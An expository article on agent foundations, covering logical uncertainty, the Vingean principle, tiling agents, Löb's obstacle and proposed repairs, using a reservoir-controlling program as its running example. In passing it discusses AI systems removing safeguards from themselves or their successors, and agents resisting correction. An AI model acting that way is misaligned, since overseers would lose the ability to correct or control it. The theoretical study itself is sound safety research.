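# Agents that reason about their own reasoning under limited computation: tiling, logical induction and self-modification

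## What it means for an agent to reason about its own reasoning

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals. In most theories of rational choice, thinking takes no time or computation, so the agent has already worked out everything its beliefs imply before it acts. A smaller body of theory, drawing on logic, probability and computer science, instead concerns agents with limited computing power. These agents must form beliefs about computations they have not carried out, including their own future reasoning and the reasoning of programs they build or rewrite.

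Suppose a program, A, operates the gates of a reservoir. Its one firm rule is never to let water come over the top of the dam, and within that rule it tries to generate as much electricity as it can. A has one minute of computing time for each decision. An engineer offers it a revised version of itself, B, which has the same goals and much the same code but an hour of computing time for each decision. A can read every line of B and must decide whether to let B operate the gates.

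A cannot test B by running it on a range of rainfall forecasts to see which gates it opens, because B takes sixty times as long to make a single decision as A has. If A could get B's answers in a minute, nobody would need B. But refusing every such offer would be a poor policy, since B would probably run the reservoir better. So A needs grounds for trusting B that don't require knowing what B will do.

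### Two kinds of not knowing

A does not know how much rain will fall next week, but it can find out by measuring the rain. A also does not know which gate B would open on a given forecast, but it needs no further observations to find out, because B's code and the forecast determine the answer and A has both. It lacks only the time to do the calculation. This kind of uncertainty, about what a computation will output or whether a statement is provable, is called logical uncertainty or computational uncertainty. The usual small example is a distant digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit at the 10³⁰th decimal place, but nobody has calculated it, and a person who had to bet on its being a 7 would sensibly put the chance at one in ten.

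Ordinary probability theory does not allow that probability of one in ten. It requires that P(ψ) be at least P(φ) whenever a statement φ implies a statement ψ, and that any statement true in every possible case have probability 1. The definition of pi determines the digit, so one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on must have probability 1, and the other nine must have probability 0. These rules describe a logically omniscient reasoner, one who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

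*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly roundabout contraption that carries a ball from the first chute to one of the other two. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to doubt which machine is in the box, but once the reasoner knows the machine, the theory allows no doubt about where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the full blueprint and still have no idea. Soares and Fallenstein think almost all practical reasoning involves some of this doubt about what follows from known facts.

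One fix is to let the reasoner consider impossible cases, such as the machine dropping the ball in a situation where it never would. Soares and Fallenstein describe a limited reasoner that considers any assignment of true and false to sentences in which it has not yet found a contradiction, and discards the assignment once it finds one. This leaves open how much probability to give each sentence in the meantime. The logical inductor offers one answer by assigning probabilities to unproved sentences much as a market sets share prices.

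### Trusting what one cannot predict

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, were in A's position because they could not foresee its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. If the programmers could have predicted its moves, the program would have been no better at chess than they were. Yet they had good reason to expect it to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games and how it compared positions.

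A person can be surer of the result a stronger reasoner will achieve than of any of the moves that produce it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A human playing against Deep Blue writes down, before each of its turns, a probability for every legal move it might make. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The human therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue is bad news for the human because it has probably found something the human missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The human can hold both sets of beliefs only because they lack the computing power to follow the move-by-move probabilities through to the end of the game.

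In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this observation into the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. They named it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. A successor here is whichever agent acts later, which could be a rewritten version of the first agent, a copy it builds, or the same agent at a later time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a human example, in which a person plans to a certain level of detail and relies on their future self to work out the rest.

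In formal work, the principle becomes a rule about how statements are written. The successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". A may try to show that for every forecast and every gate setting, if B chooses that setting on that forecast, the water stays below the top of the dam. A may not list B's choices and check them one at a time.

A reader's comment beneath the Arbital entry correctly objects that anyone with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. The principle therefore depends on A having too little time to work through B's reasoning. It also doesn't apply in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where the weaker player already knows the best move.

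The problem also arises within a single program, because A after two minutes of thought is already a successor to A after one. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, applies the problem to a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player should do so only if it expects its further thoughts to aim at winning, but it cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be.

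### Tiling, and what it is for

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines "trust" narrowly. It divides an agent's life into moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment A trusts a later moment B if A does not prefer to modify B when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. A might leave B alone if the only option is to switch B off, but still want to rewrite B's forecasting routine if it could.

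Building on this, they say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties does not prefer to remove them from its successors, even when available modifications could do so. The term evokes one tile repeating across a floor.

A desirable property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose A wants its successors to keep the rule about the dam. Its case for B depends on B respecting the rule, reasoning soundly, and taking the same care when somebody offers B a successor of its own. If any of these can fail, the rule can be lost. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole agent designs rather than single properties. The definition of tiling also covers bad properties. A program that cared about electricity and ignored the dam could reliably pass that indifference on to its successors.

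The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. For example, if opening a gate has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −50, its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, A's policy lists a gate setting for each possible forecast. Anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation.

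Demski and colleagues see four uses for theorems about tiling. The original use concerns AI systems and the AI systems they build. A developer who gives a system safeguards would like to know that it will have no motive to remove them from itself or from whatever it builds. If the earlier agent is a human instead, the question is when people can justifiably trust a machine's decisions, which Demski and colleagues think is perhaps even more important. If the machine is the one trusting the human, tiling becomes a way to study corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system not to interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down.

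The remaining use, judging theories of rational choice, is not specific to AI. A theory that advises its followers to switch to a different theory is flawed, at least by its own standards. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action physically causes, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer affect the contents. But a day before the prediction is made, the same theory recommends becoming the sort of agent that takes only the closed box. How much this counts against the theory depends on whether one accepts stability as a condition of rationality, and Demski and colleagues themselves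 call that condition rather strict. They also concede that the theorems are far from yielding practical advice in any of the four areas.

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than the formal work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that such a machine might set off a feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) explains that this machine may rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search has found a proof in favour of the change. The study of tiling began with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper. It developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Soares and Fallenstein also worked, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the pair's technical report on Vingean reflection. Few people have stayed with the problem, and Abram Demski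 has been the most persistent. *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS, lists him at an organisation called AFFINE. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes working through spring 2025 with four mentees, Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. He also describes following *Understanding Trust* with a second paper, in which any action might, as far as the agent knows, disrupt its own computation. James Payor, working separately, posted a short result, *Working through a small tiling result*, in May 2025.

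### Programs and theories that refer to themselves

All this supposes that A can refer to A. There seems to be an obstacle: to reason about its own source code a program would have to contain that code, which would have to contain the code again, and so on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a one-line proof that literal containment is impossible, since a proper part of a finite text is always shorter than the whole. The way out is to store a description and a procedure for expanding it. An instruction in English can do it:

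> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces the same line again, quotation marks included. The words outside the marks act as a procedure, and the words inside are data that the procedure uses twice. A quine is a program that prints its own text in this way. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick by showing that, for any calculation on a program's text, some program performs that calculation on its own text. Demski and colleagues study a decision rule in which the agent's choice depends on expectations about that same choice, and they note that quines resolve the circularity.

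The counterpart in logic uses a formal theory, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a machine can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A finite run of a program is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode such strings, so we can translate "B, given this forecast, opens gate 3" into arithmetic.

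Proofs are finite strings too, so there is an arithmetical sentence expressing that some number encodes a valid PA proof of φ. Logicians abbreviate it □φ, where □ is PA's provability predicate. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, which is the claim, made from outside the theory, that a proof of φ exists, whereas □φ is a sentence that can be used inside PA's own proofs. The two are connected in one direction. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out in PA.

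Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma, which is quining carried out in arithmetic. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "G has this property". When the property is unprovability, PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows in a few steps. The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA.

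1. Suppose PA proves G. Then it proves □G, by the connection above, and it proves ¬□G, by the choice of G. So PA is inconsistent. A consistent PA does not prove G.
2. The argument in step 1 is elementary enough for PA to carry out itself. PA therefore proves "if ¬□⊥, then ¬□G", and hence "if ¬□⊥, then G".
3. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and the same holds for any stronger consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list. This is no particular reason to doubt PA, and some stronger theories do prove it consistent.

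Suppose that A and B in the reservoir example each act only on a PA proof that their action is safe. This design is plausible because people already use formal logic where they need very high reliability; Soares and Fallenstein mention autopilot software. A would like to reason that B will act only on a proof of safety, that whatever PA proves is true, and that B's actions will therefore be safe. This argument satisfies the Vingean principle because it never mentions a particular action. But the claim that whatever PA proves is true, when applied to the sentence ⊥, amounts to the consistency of PA, which A cannot prove in PA. Löb's theorem shows that PA cannot prove the instance of this claim for any sentence that it does not already prove.

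## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust a copy of itself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives a general form of the rule that A and B follow. The agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, which might be PA or something stronger. It takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. For the reservoir program, G is that the water stays below the top of the dam, and b might be opening gate 3 halfway. Building or installing a successor is also an action, so A may hand the gates to B only if T proves that the handover leads to G.

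The rule is attractive because it doesn't restrict how the agent comes up with its ideas. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, split the agent in two. A clever but untrusted part proposes an action with a proof, and a simple part checks the proof and takes a default action if the check fails. As long as T proves only true statements, a bad proposer can make the agent useless but cannot make it do worse than the default.

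### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to □H, so that H in effect asserts its own provability. Gödel's unprovable sentence asserts the opposite, but it was unclear what to expect of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Martin Löb answered the question three years later by proving something more general:

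> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here □ stands for provability in T, where T is any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer could list. Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition, so PA proves it. The theorem is surprising because everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true.

*Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, an article on LessWrong, gets the theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines:

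1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T* be T with the extra axiom ¬φ. Then T* proves ¬□φ.
2. T* is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, since deriving a contradiction from ¬φ is a way of proving φ. T* can prove this equivalence, so from ¬□φ it can prove that T* is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent, and T proves φ.

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for that case.

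### The derivation

Suppose B uses the same theory T and the same rule as A. Write S(b) for the sentence "b leads to G", and assume that the gates' default setting is safe, in case B finds no proof at all. Under the Vingean principle, A has to argue about all of B's possible choices at once:

1. T proves that, for every b, if B takes b, then □S(b). A can establish this by reading B's code, which sends no command to the gates until a proof has passed the check.
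2. T proves that, for every b, if □S(b), then S(b).
3. From lines 1 and 2, T proves that, for every b, if B takes b, then S(b). So whatever B does leads to G, and A may hand over the gates.

The problem is line 2. If T proves it for every b, then T proves □S(b) → S(b) for each particular b, and by Löb's theorem T also proves S(b) for each one. T would then prove, for example, that keeping every gate shut through a flood leads to G. A can therefore complete the argument only if T proves that every possible action is safe. B's proof check would then accept any action, and A's approval of B would be no evidence that B is safe.

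If T proves only true statements and at least one action is unsafe, then T does not prove line 2, and A must reject B even though B is safe. This is called the Löbian obstacle. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing a draft of the 2013 paper.

The derivation doesn't depend on B being faster than A. A's argument for trusting B also fails if B is an exact copy of A, or even A itself an hour later, because in this framework leaving its own code unchanged is an action that also needs a proof.

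Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reaches the same difficulty from a more modest starting point. An agent M is waiting to establish some sentence before acting on it. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system and alerts M when it has proved the sentence. The alert tells M that the sentence is provable, but M cannot infer the sentence from this, even if it knows that the assistant reasons correctly. If the assistant also sent the proof, M could check it line by line. But this helps only with proofs that already exist, and A has to decide about B before B has proved anything.

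### What happens if the agent is given the missing axiom

One could add line 2 to T as an axiom. The axiom has to refer to provability in the enlarged theory, which includes the axiom itself, but the diagonal lemma makes this self-reference possible.

Suppose there is a flood and B has two possible actions, opening the gates and keeping them shut. Keeping them shut sends water over the dam. Let S be the false sentence "keeping the gates shut leads to G". The new axiom gives T the implication □S → S, and T can then prove S as follows:

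1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → S). In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then keeping the gates shut is safe".
2. T proves □L → □S. For if L is provable, then so is □L → S, by line 1. The sentence □L is provable as well, because T can check a proof of L. Putting the two together, S is provable.
3. The new axiom takes T from □S to S, so T proves □L → S.
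4. By line 1, □L → S is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With line 3, this gives S.

No step uses any fact about water or gates. If T contains enough hydrology to prove that shut gates will flood the dam, it is inconsistent and proves every sentence. If it doesn't, it merely has a false theorem, and B's rule lets B keep the gates shut. The same thing happens in Fallenstein and Soares's model, where T would rate every possible action at least as good as the successor's default. They point out that the default would then be the worst possible policy.

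Line 2 relies on Löb's three properties of provability. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. And T can prove that anything provable is provably provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same analysis to logics of knowledge, where □ means "the agent knows that". The same proof works in any logic that has all these properties, allows self-referential sentences, and has an agent that knows that whatever it knows is true. Banning self-reference would block the proof, but it would be awkward, because people reason about self-referential sentences without much trouble. Game theory even uses one to define common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

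Fallenstein and Soares also give an example, which they call the procrastination paradox, that needs almost no formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting is fine. But the same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

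With the extra axiom, the agent's argument for waiting becomes a valid proof. Without it, an agent using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button by default. The weakness that makes the agent reject good successors also stops it from putting off the press forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This constrains the proposed repairs, such as giving each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's.

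### Approving one change at a time

A natural objection is that A doesn't need general trust in B, because it could demand a separate safety proof for each modification. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, but engineers still verify large programs by writing them in a way that makes verification possible. A could do the same, for instance by sorting the possible states of the reservoir into finitely many groups, working out which groups can follow which under a proposed controller, and checking that the dam doesn't overflow in any reachable group. This method would reject some safe controllers, but that seems a minor drawback.

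This correctly describes what A should do, but A's rule already requires it. The obstacle is what the proof has to show when the new program will itself act on proofs, not that some safe programs are impossible to verify. If B can build a successor, the proof that B is safe must also cover that successor, whatever it builds, and so on. A cannot inspect these later programs, because nobody has designed them yet and their designers may be far more capable than A. A could try to argue that they will all be safe because each program accepts only successors it has proved safe. A's own builders rely on this argument when they expect a proof-checking agent to be safe. They can use it because they believe that what T proves is true, but A cannot prove that in T.

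The obstacle therefore prevents A from accepting the general claim that whatever B proves safe is safe. A can still approve any particular gate setting for which B supplies a proof, and it can install a simple controller whose behaviour it can verify directly. If A's rule requires only that a change be no worse than making no change, A can also rewrite its own code, provided it can prove that the rewrite leaves every decision unchanged.

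A system can modify itself quite extensively when each change is approved case by case. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A program at the bottom can change the rules by which the interpreter above runs it, but every change needs a proof that expressions that already had a meaning keep it. The proof must be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One permitted change makes a number act as multiplication when it stands where a function should, so that (2 3 4) comes out as 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The system refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. Even the conditions for accepting changes can change, subject to approval one level up. Lean's proof checker stays fixed and trusted, so the system never has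 to prove that its own standard of proof is reliable. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection of this kind among the open questions.

A more basic disagreement is over whether a self-modifying system would rely on formal proof at all. People predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without it, and a program could test its modifications in simulation. The usual reply is that it is hard to see how testing alone could make the risk low enough. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, a system that made a billion changes would do serious damage about a thousand times on average. This argument supports using proofs for many of the changes, but it doesn't show that the system must also prove its successors' reasoning sound in general.

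Giving up proofs may not solve the problem either. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and others to avoid the obstacle is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

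### A limit on systems that people trust

A's builders can draw a conclusion about A that A cannot draw, because they assume that its proofs are right. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, base an impossibility theorem on a similar gap. They consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it is randomised, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
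- A group of people trusts the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, a system V reads a program and outputs "well-behaved" if it finds that the program always stops, "not well-behaved" if it finds that it doesn't, or "don't know". V itself always stops and uses no randomness. A second program, D, runs V on D's own code. If V outputs "well-behaved", D loops forever, and otherwise D stops at once. An output of "well-behaved" would therefore be false, so if V is accurate, it never gives that output, and D stops. Anyone who trusts V to be accurate can thus prove that D is well-behaved, but V can never output that answer.

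These definitions are very strict. A system that made a single mistake would not count as accurate, and one that solved every problem humans can solve except D would not count as reasoning at human level. The human's proof also takes V's accuracy as a premise, so someone who was only 99.9 per cent sure that V was accurate would not have a proof that D stops. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and that V might still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that humans are better reasoners than machines in general. A new version of V could have the right answer about D built in, but another program, constructed in the same way, would defeat that version.

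Some of the limit remains even when perfect accuracy is not required. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always halts, there is a randomised program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. Another version of the result replaces halting with never entering a state that someone has defined as harmful.

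A version of this result also holds for limited computing time. For any number of steps N, there is a program for which a short proof, assuming V is trustworthy, shows that it will not stop within N steps. V must answer "don't know" about this program unless V itself runs for nearly N steps.

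## Ways to restore trust between proof-based agents

A cannot prove in T that whatever B proves in T is true. The simplest way around this Löbian obstacle is for B to use a weaker theory, because A could then prove in T that whatever B proves is true.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let PA₁ be PA₀ plus an axiom "if PA₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, including statements about an arbitrary action b. Let PA₂ add the same axioms about PA₁, and so on. Each new axiom concerns only the theory below, so no theory asserts its own soundness, which by Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. Suppose the reservoir program starts with PA₅ and engineers offer it five rewrites in turn.

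| Program | Theory it acts on | Strongest theory in the series that it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PA₅ | PA₄ |
| First rewrite | PA₄ | PA₃ |
| Second rewrite | PA₃ | PA₂ |
| Third rewrite | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Fourth rewrite | PA₁ | PA₀ |
| Fifth rewrite | PA₀ | none |

The fifth rewrite could still trust successors that use fragments of PA, but those fragments are even weaker. Each program's proof system also proves fewer theorems than the last. PA₅ proves that PA₄ is consistent and PA₄ does not, so a later program may miss a safety proof that an earlier one would have found, even on much faster hardware.

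A program's later self also counts as a successor, so if each decision requires trusting a successor, a program that starts with PA₅ and decides once a minute runs out of theories in five minutes. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this. A program using PA_ω, which combines all the numbered theories, can trust a successor that uses PA₁₀₀₀ or PA₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but once it has picked one, only finitely many steps remain.

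### Theories that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives two constructions with an infinite sequence of successors in which no agent's theory falls below a fixed strength.

In outline, one way to restore trust uses ZFC and an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. T_n consists of PA and an axiom stating that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_{n+1} is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. For any particular n, checking the numbers up to n is a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the check finds no contradiction, so T_n can prove that T_{n+1} is sound. Agent A can therefore use T₀ and trust an agent B that uses T₁, and B can trust a successor that uses T₂.

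If ZFC is consistent, then every T_n is too, even though the descent is endless. Suppose some T_n were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by checking the proof of the contradiction. But ZFC can also prove that if ZFC itself were inconsistent, the descent would stop at some number. Every theory from that number on would amount to plain PA, and all the earlier ones would be true, so T_n would be consistent. ZFC would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. The theories can be consistent without being true, and they do prove some falsehoods.

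The other construction, called parametric polymorphism, uses one theory throughout. The theory, T_κ, has an extra symbol κ for a whole number that its axioms never specify. Its new axioms say that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1). The rule for acting changes as well. An agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that the dam will be safe for κ steps, counting the present one. If handing over the gates leaves them in a safe position for one step, A can reason as follows:

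1. B will act only on a T_κ proof that the dam is safe for κ steps from B's action.
2. If κ > 0, the new axiom lets A conclude that the dam is safe for κ − 1 steps from B's action.
3. B acts one step after the handover, so the dam is safe for κ steps from the handover.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show.

A can therefore approve B, which has exactly the same theory and rule, and B can approve its own successor in the same way.

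T_κ is true whichever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If the theorems are true with κ read as 6, for example, then the axioms are true with κ read as 7, because they then mean only that the theorems hold for 6. So if T_κ proves that the dam is safe for κ steps, the dam is safe for any number of steps. A cannot prove this, although its builders can see that it is true.

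Löb's theorem does no harm because T_κ proves that □φ → φ holds if κ > 0, but cannot prove that κ > 0. This condition limits what agents can learn from each other's proofs. If B reports a proof that a gate motor works, A learns only that κ = 0 or the motor works. That is enough for A's rule, which requires nothing when κ = 0. But if B's conclusion rested on a similar report from a third program, A would learn only that κ is at most 1 or the motor works, which may not be enough. Weaver calls both constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he considers probably unavoidable for the problem as stated.

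### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own repair starts with an agent that is waiting to establish a statement φ before it acts. One could let it act on a proof that φ is provable as well as on a proof of φ. This rule handles simple reports from an assistant, but it doesn't cover an agent that knows only that φ is either true or provable, without knowing which. It also doesn't cover an agent that knows each of the statements φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable but can't prove that they all hold.

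Weaver therefore adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. An agent may infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but the reverse inference is not generally valid. Whatever follows from assertible statements is assertible, and if every instance φ(n) is assertible, so is the claim that φ holds for all n. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, which Löb's theorem allows because assertibility does not generally imply truth. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if φ would justify an action, "φ is assertible" also justifies it.

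The agent now acts on statements that it may be unable to assert outright. It also has to give up the assumption that every statement is either assertible or not, because otherwise the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would make a falsehood assertible. But Weaver shows that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

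Letting a successor act is harder than letting it report. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean protecting part of its code from rewriting. His other suggestion is to repeat "it is assertible that" in front of the goal. Each agent needs one more repetition than its successor, so if Agent 1 needs κ₁ and Agent 2 needs κ₂, then κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When Agent 2 proves that the goal is assertible to κ₂ levels, Agent 1 can conclude that it is assertible to κ₁ levels, as required.

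Ordinary whole numbers can't descend forever like this. Weaver observes that any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too. He also assumes that his guarantee against false sentences still holds, but that seems to be wrong. For each n, the system can prove that κ₁ is at least n. By the principle about instances, it is then assertible that κ₁ is at least as large as every whole number, including κ₁ + 1. This contradiction makes every statement assertible, so every action would pass the test. Weaver's treatment of reports avoids the problem because it doesn't use these numbers.

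### Giving up introspection

Löb's argument also needs the principle that anything provable is provably provable. In a logic of belief, the corresponding principle is positive introspection, which means that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops this principle for both knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics either assume or imply it. For example, if an agent's knowledge is always true and it always knows when it doesn't know something, then it must also always know when it does.

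Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics, in which knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent. In one, an agent believes φ only if it is possible, given what it believes, that it knows φ. The other requires only that this be possible given what it knows. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because that would bring introspection back.

These logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem, but they are still subject to the knower paradox, which doesn't use introspection. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know K, which means that K is true. This is a proof of K, and in Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it does know K, which is a contradiction. The belief half of the logics avoids the paradox because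 beliefs need not be true, but then the agent lacks the general assurance that A needed, that what it believes is true.

It would also take some effort to build a proof-based agent without introspection, because a program that keeps a record of its proofs can look up what it has proved.

### Asking for a proof at each handover

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, reduces the problem to two questions a program X might face: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors starting from it. A program that accepts only provable winners cannot accept itself, for the same reason that A cannot accept B.

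Changing X to accept Y whenever PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins" would make X accept itself, but also every loser. Suppose Y refuses chocolate. If the sentence were provable, X would accept Y and so would not win, which would make the sentence true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence itself, and X accepts Y.

The post's better rule is based on how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X clearly accepts itself, and it also wins. X cannot lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and the same argument applies to every larger number of steps.

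Payor gets a similar result by changing what counts as a good program. He first calls X good if every chain of accepted successors starting from X takes the chocolate. A program that accepts Y when □good(Y) can approve itself only by proving "for every Y, if □good(Y), then good(Y)". This is line 2 of A's failed argument again. If Y refuses chocolate, it amounts to the consistency of the theory. Payor's new definition is:

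> good_new(X) holds exactly when X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □good_new(Y).

The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good_new(Y). To accept itself, it must prove "for every Y, if □good_new(Y), then □good_new(Y)", which is a tautology. The definition of good_new refers to itself only inside the provability predicate, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a predicate exists. A reader pointed out that, by Löb's theorem, all predicates that fit the definition are provably equivalent, which resolved the reader's earlier worry that programs using different ones would reject each other.

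The program only needs to establish that there will be a proof at each handover. It never has to infer that a successor is good from the fact that it is provably good. If its builders believe that the theory proves only truths, they can make that inference themselves and conclude that each proof in a chain is correct and that the whole chain takes the chocolate.

The new program also accepts the old program and every successor the old program would accept. But it rejects a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To accept that program, the new program would have to infer that a statement is provable from the fact that the statement is provably provable, which Löb's theorem again rules out. Payor calls the repair brittle and says someone else proposed the idea 13 years earlier. He suspects that a better theory would track the lengths of proofs and make such special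 adjustments unnecessary.

### The procrastination paradox

These repairs give different results when the goal is to bring something about rather than to prevent it, as with the agent that forever puts off pressing a button. An endless line of agents, one for each minute, can also put it off forever if each uses a theory that proves the next agent's theory sound. Agent n waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. Agent n + 1 will either press or wait, and if it waits, it has a proof that some agent after it will press. Agent n can prove that this proof is right, so it waits, and so does every other agent. Each theory has then proved something false, so if each theory in an endless line proves the next one sound, they cannot all be true.

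The series based on ZFC has this problem, but it is still safe for the reservoir, at least if A can describe the reservoir as a computation. If the water ever came over the dam, it would do so at some particular step, and PA could verify this by calculating that far. A consistent theory that includes PA therefore cannot prove that the dam is safe forever when it is not. This argument does not work for "someone will press the button eventually", because if that statement is false, there is no particular minute at which it becomes false.

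Payor's condition has the same limitation. To adapt it to the button, we could call a program good if it presses the button or hands over to a program that is provably good. A program that always waits and hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when it is provably good. The statement that it is good is therefore a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem, so the program passes the test without ever pressing the button.

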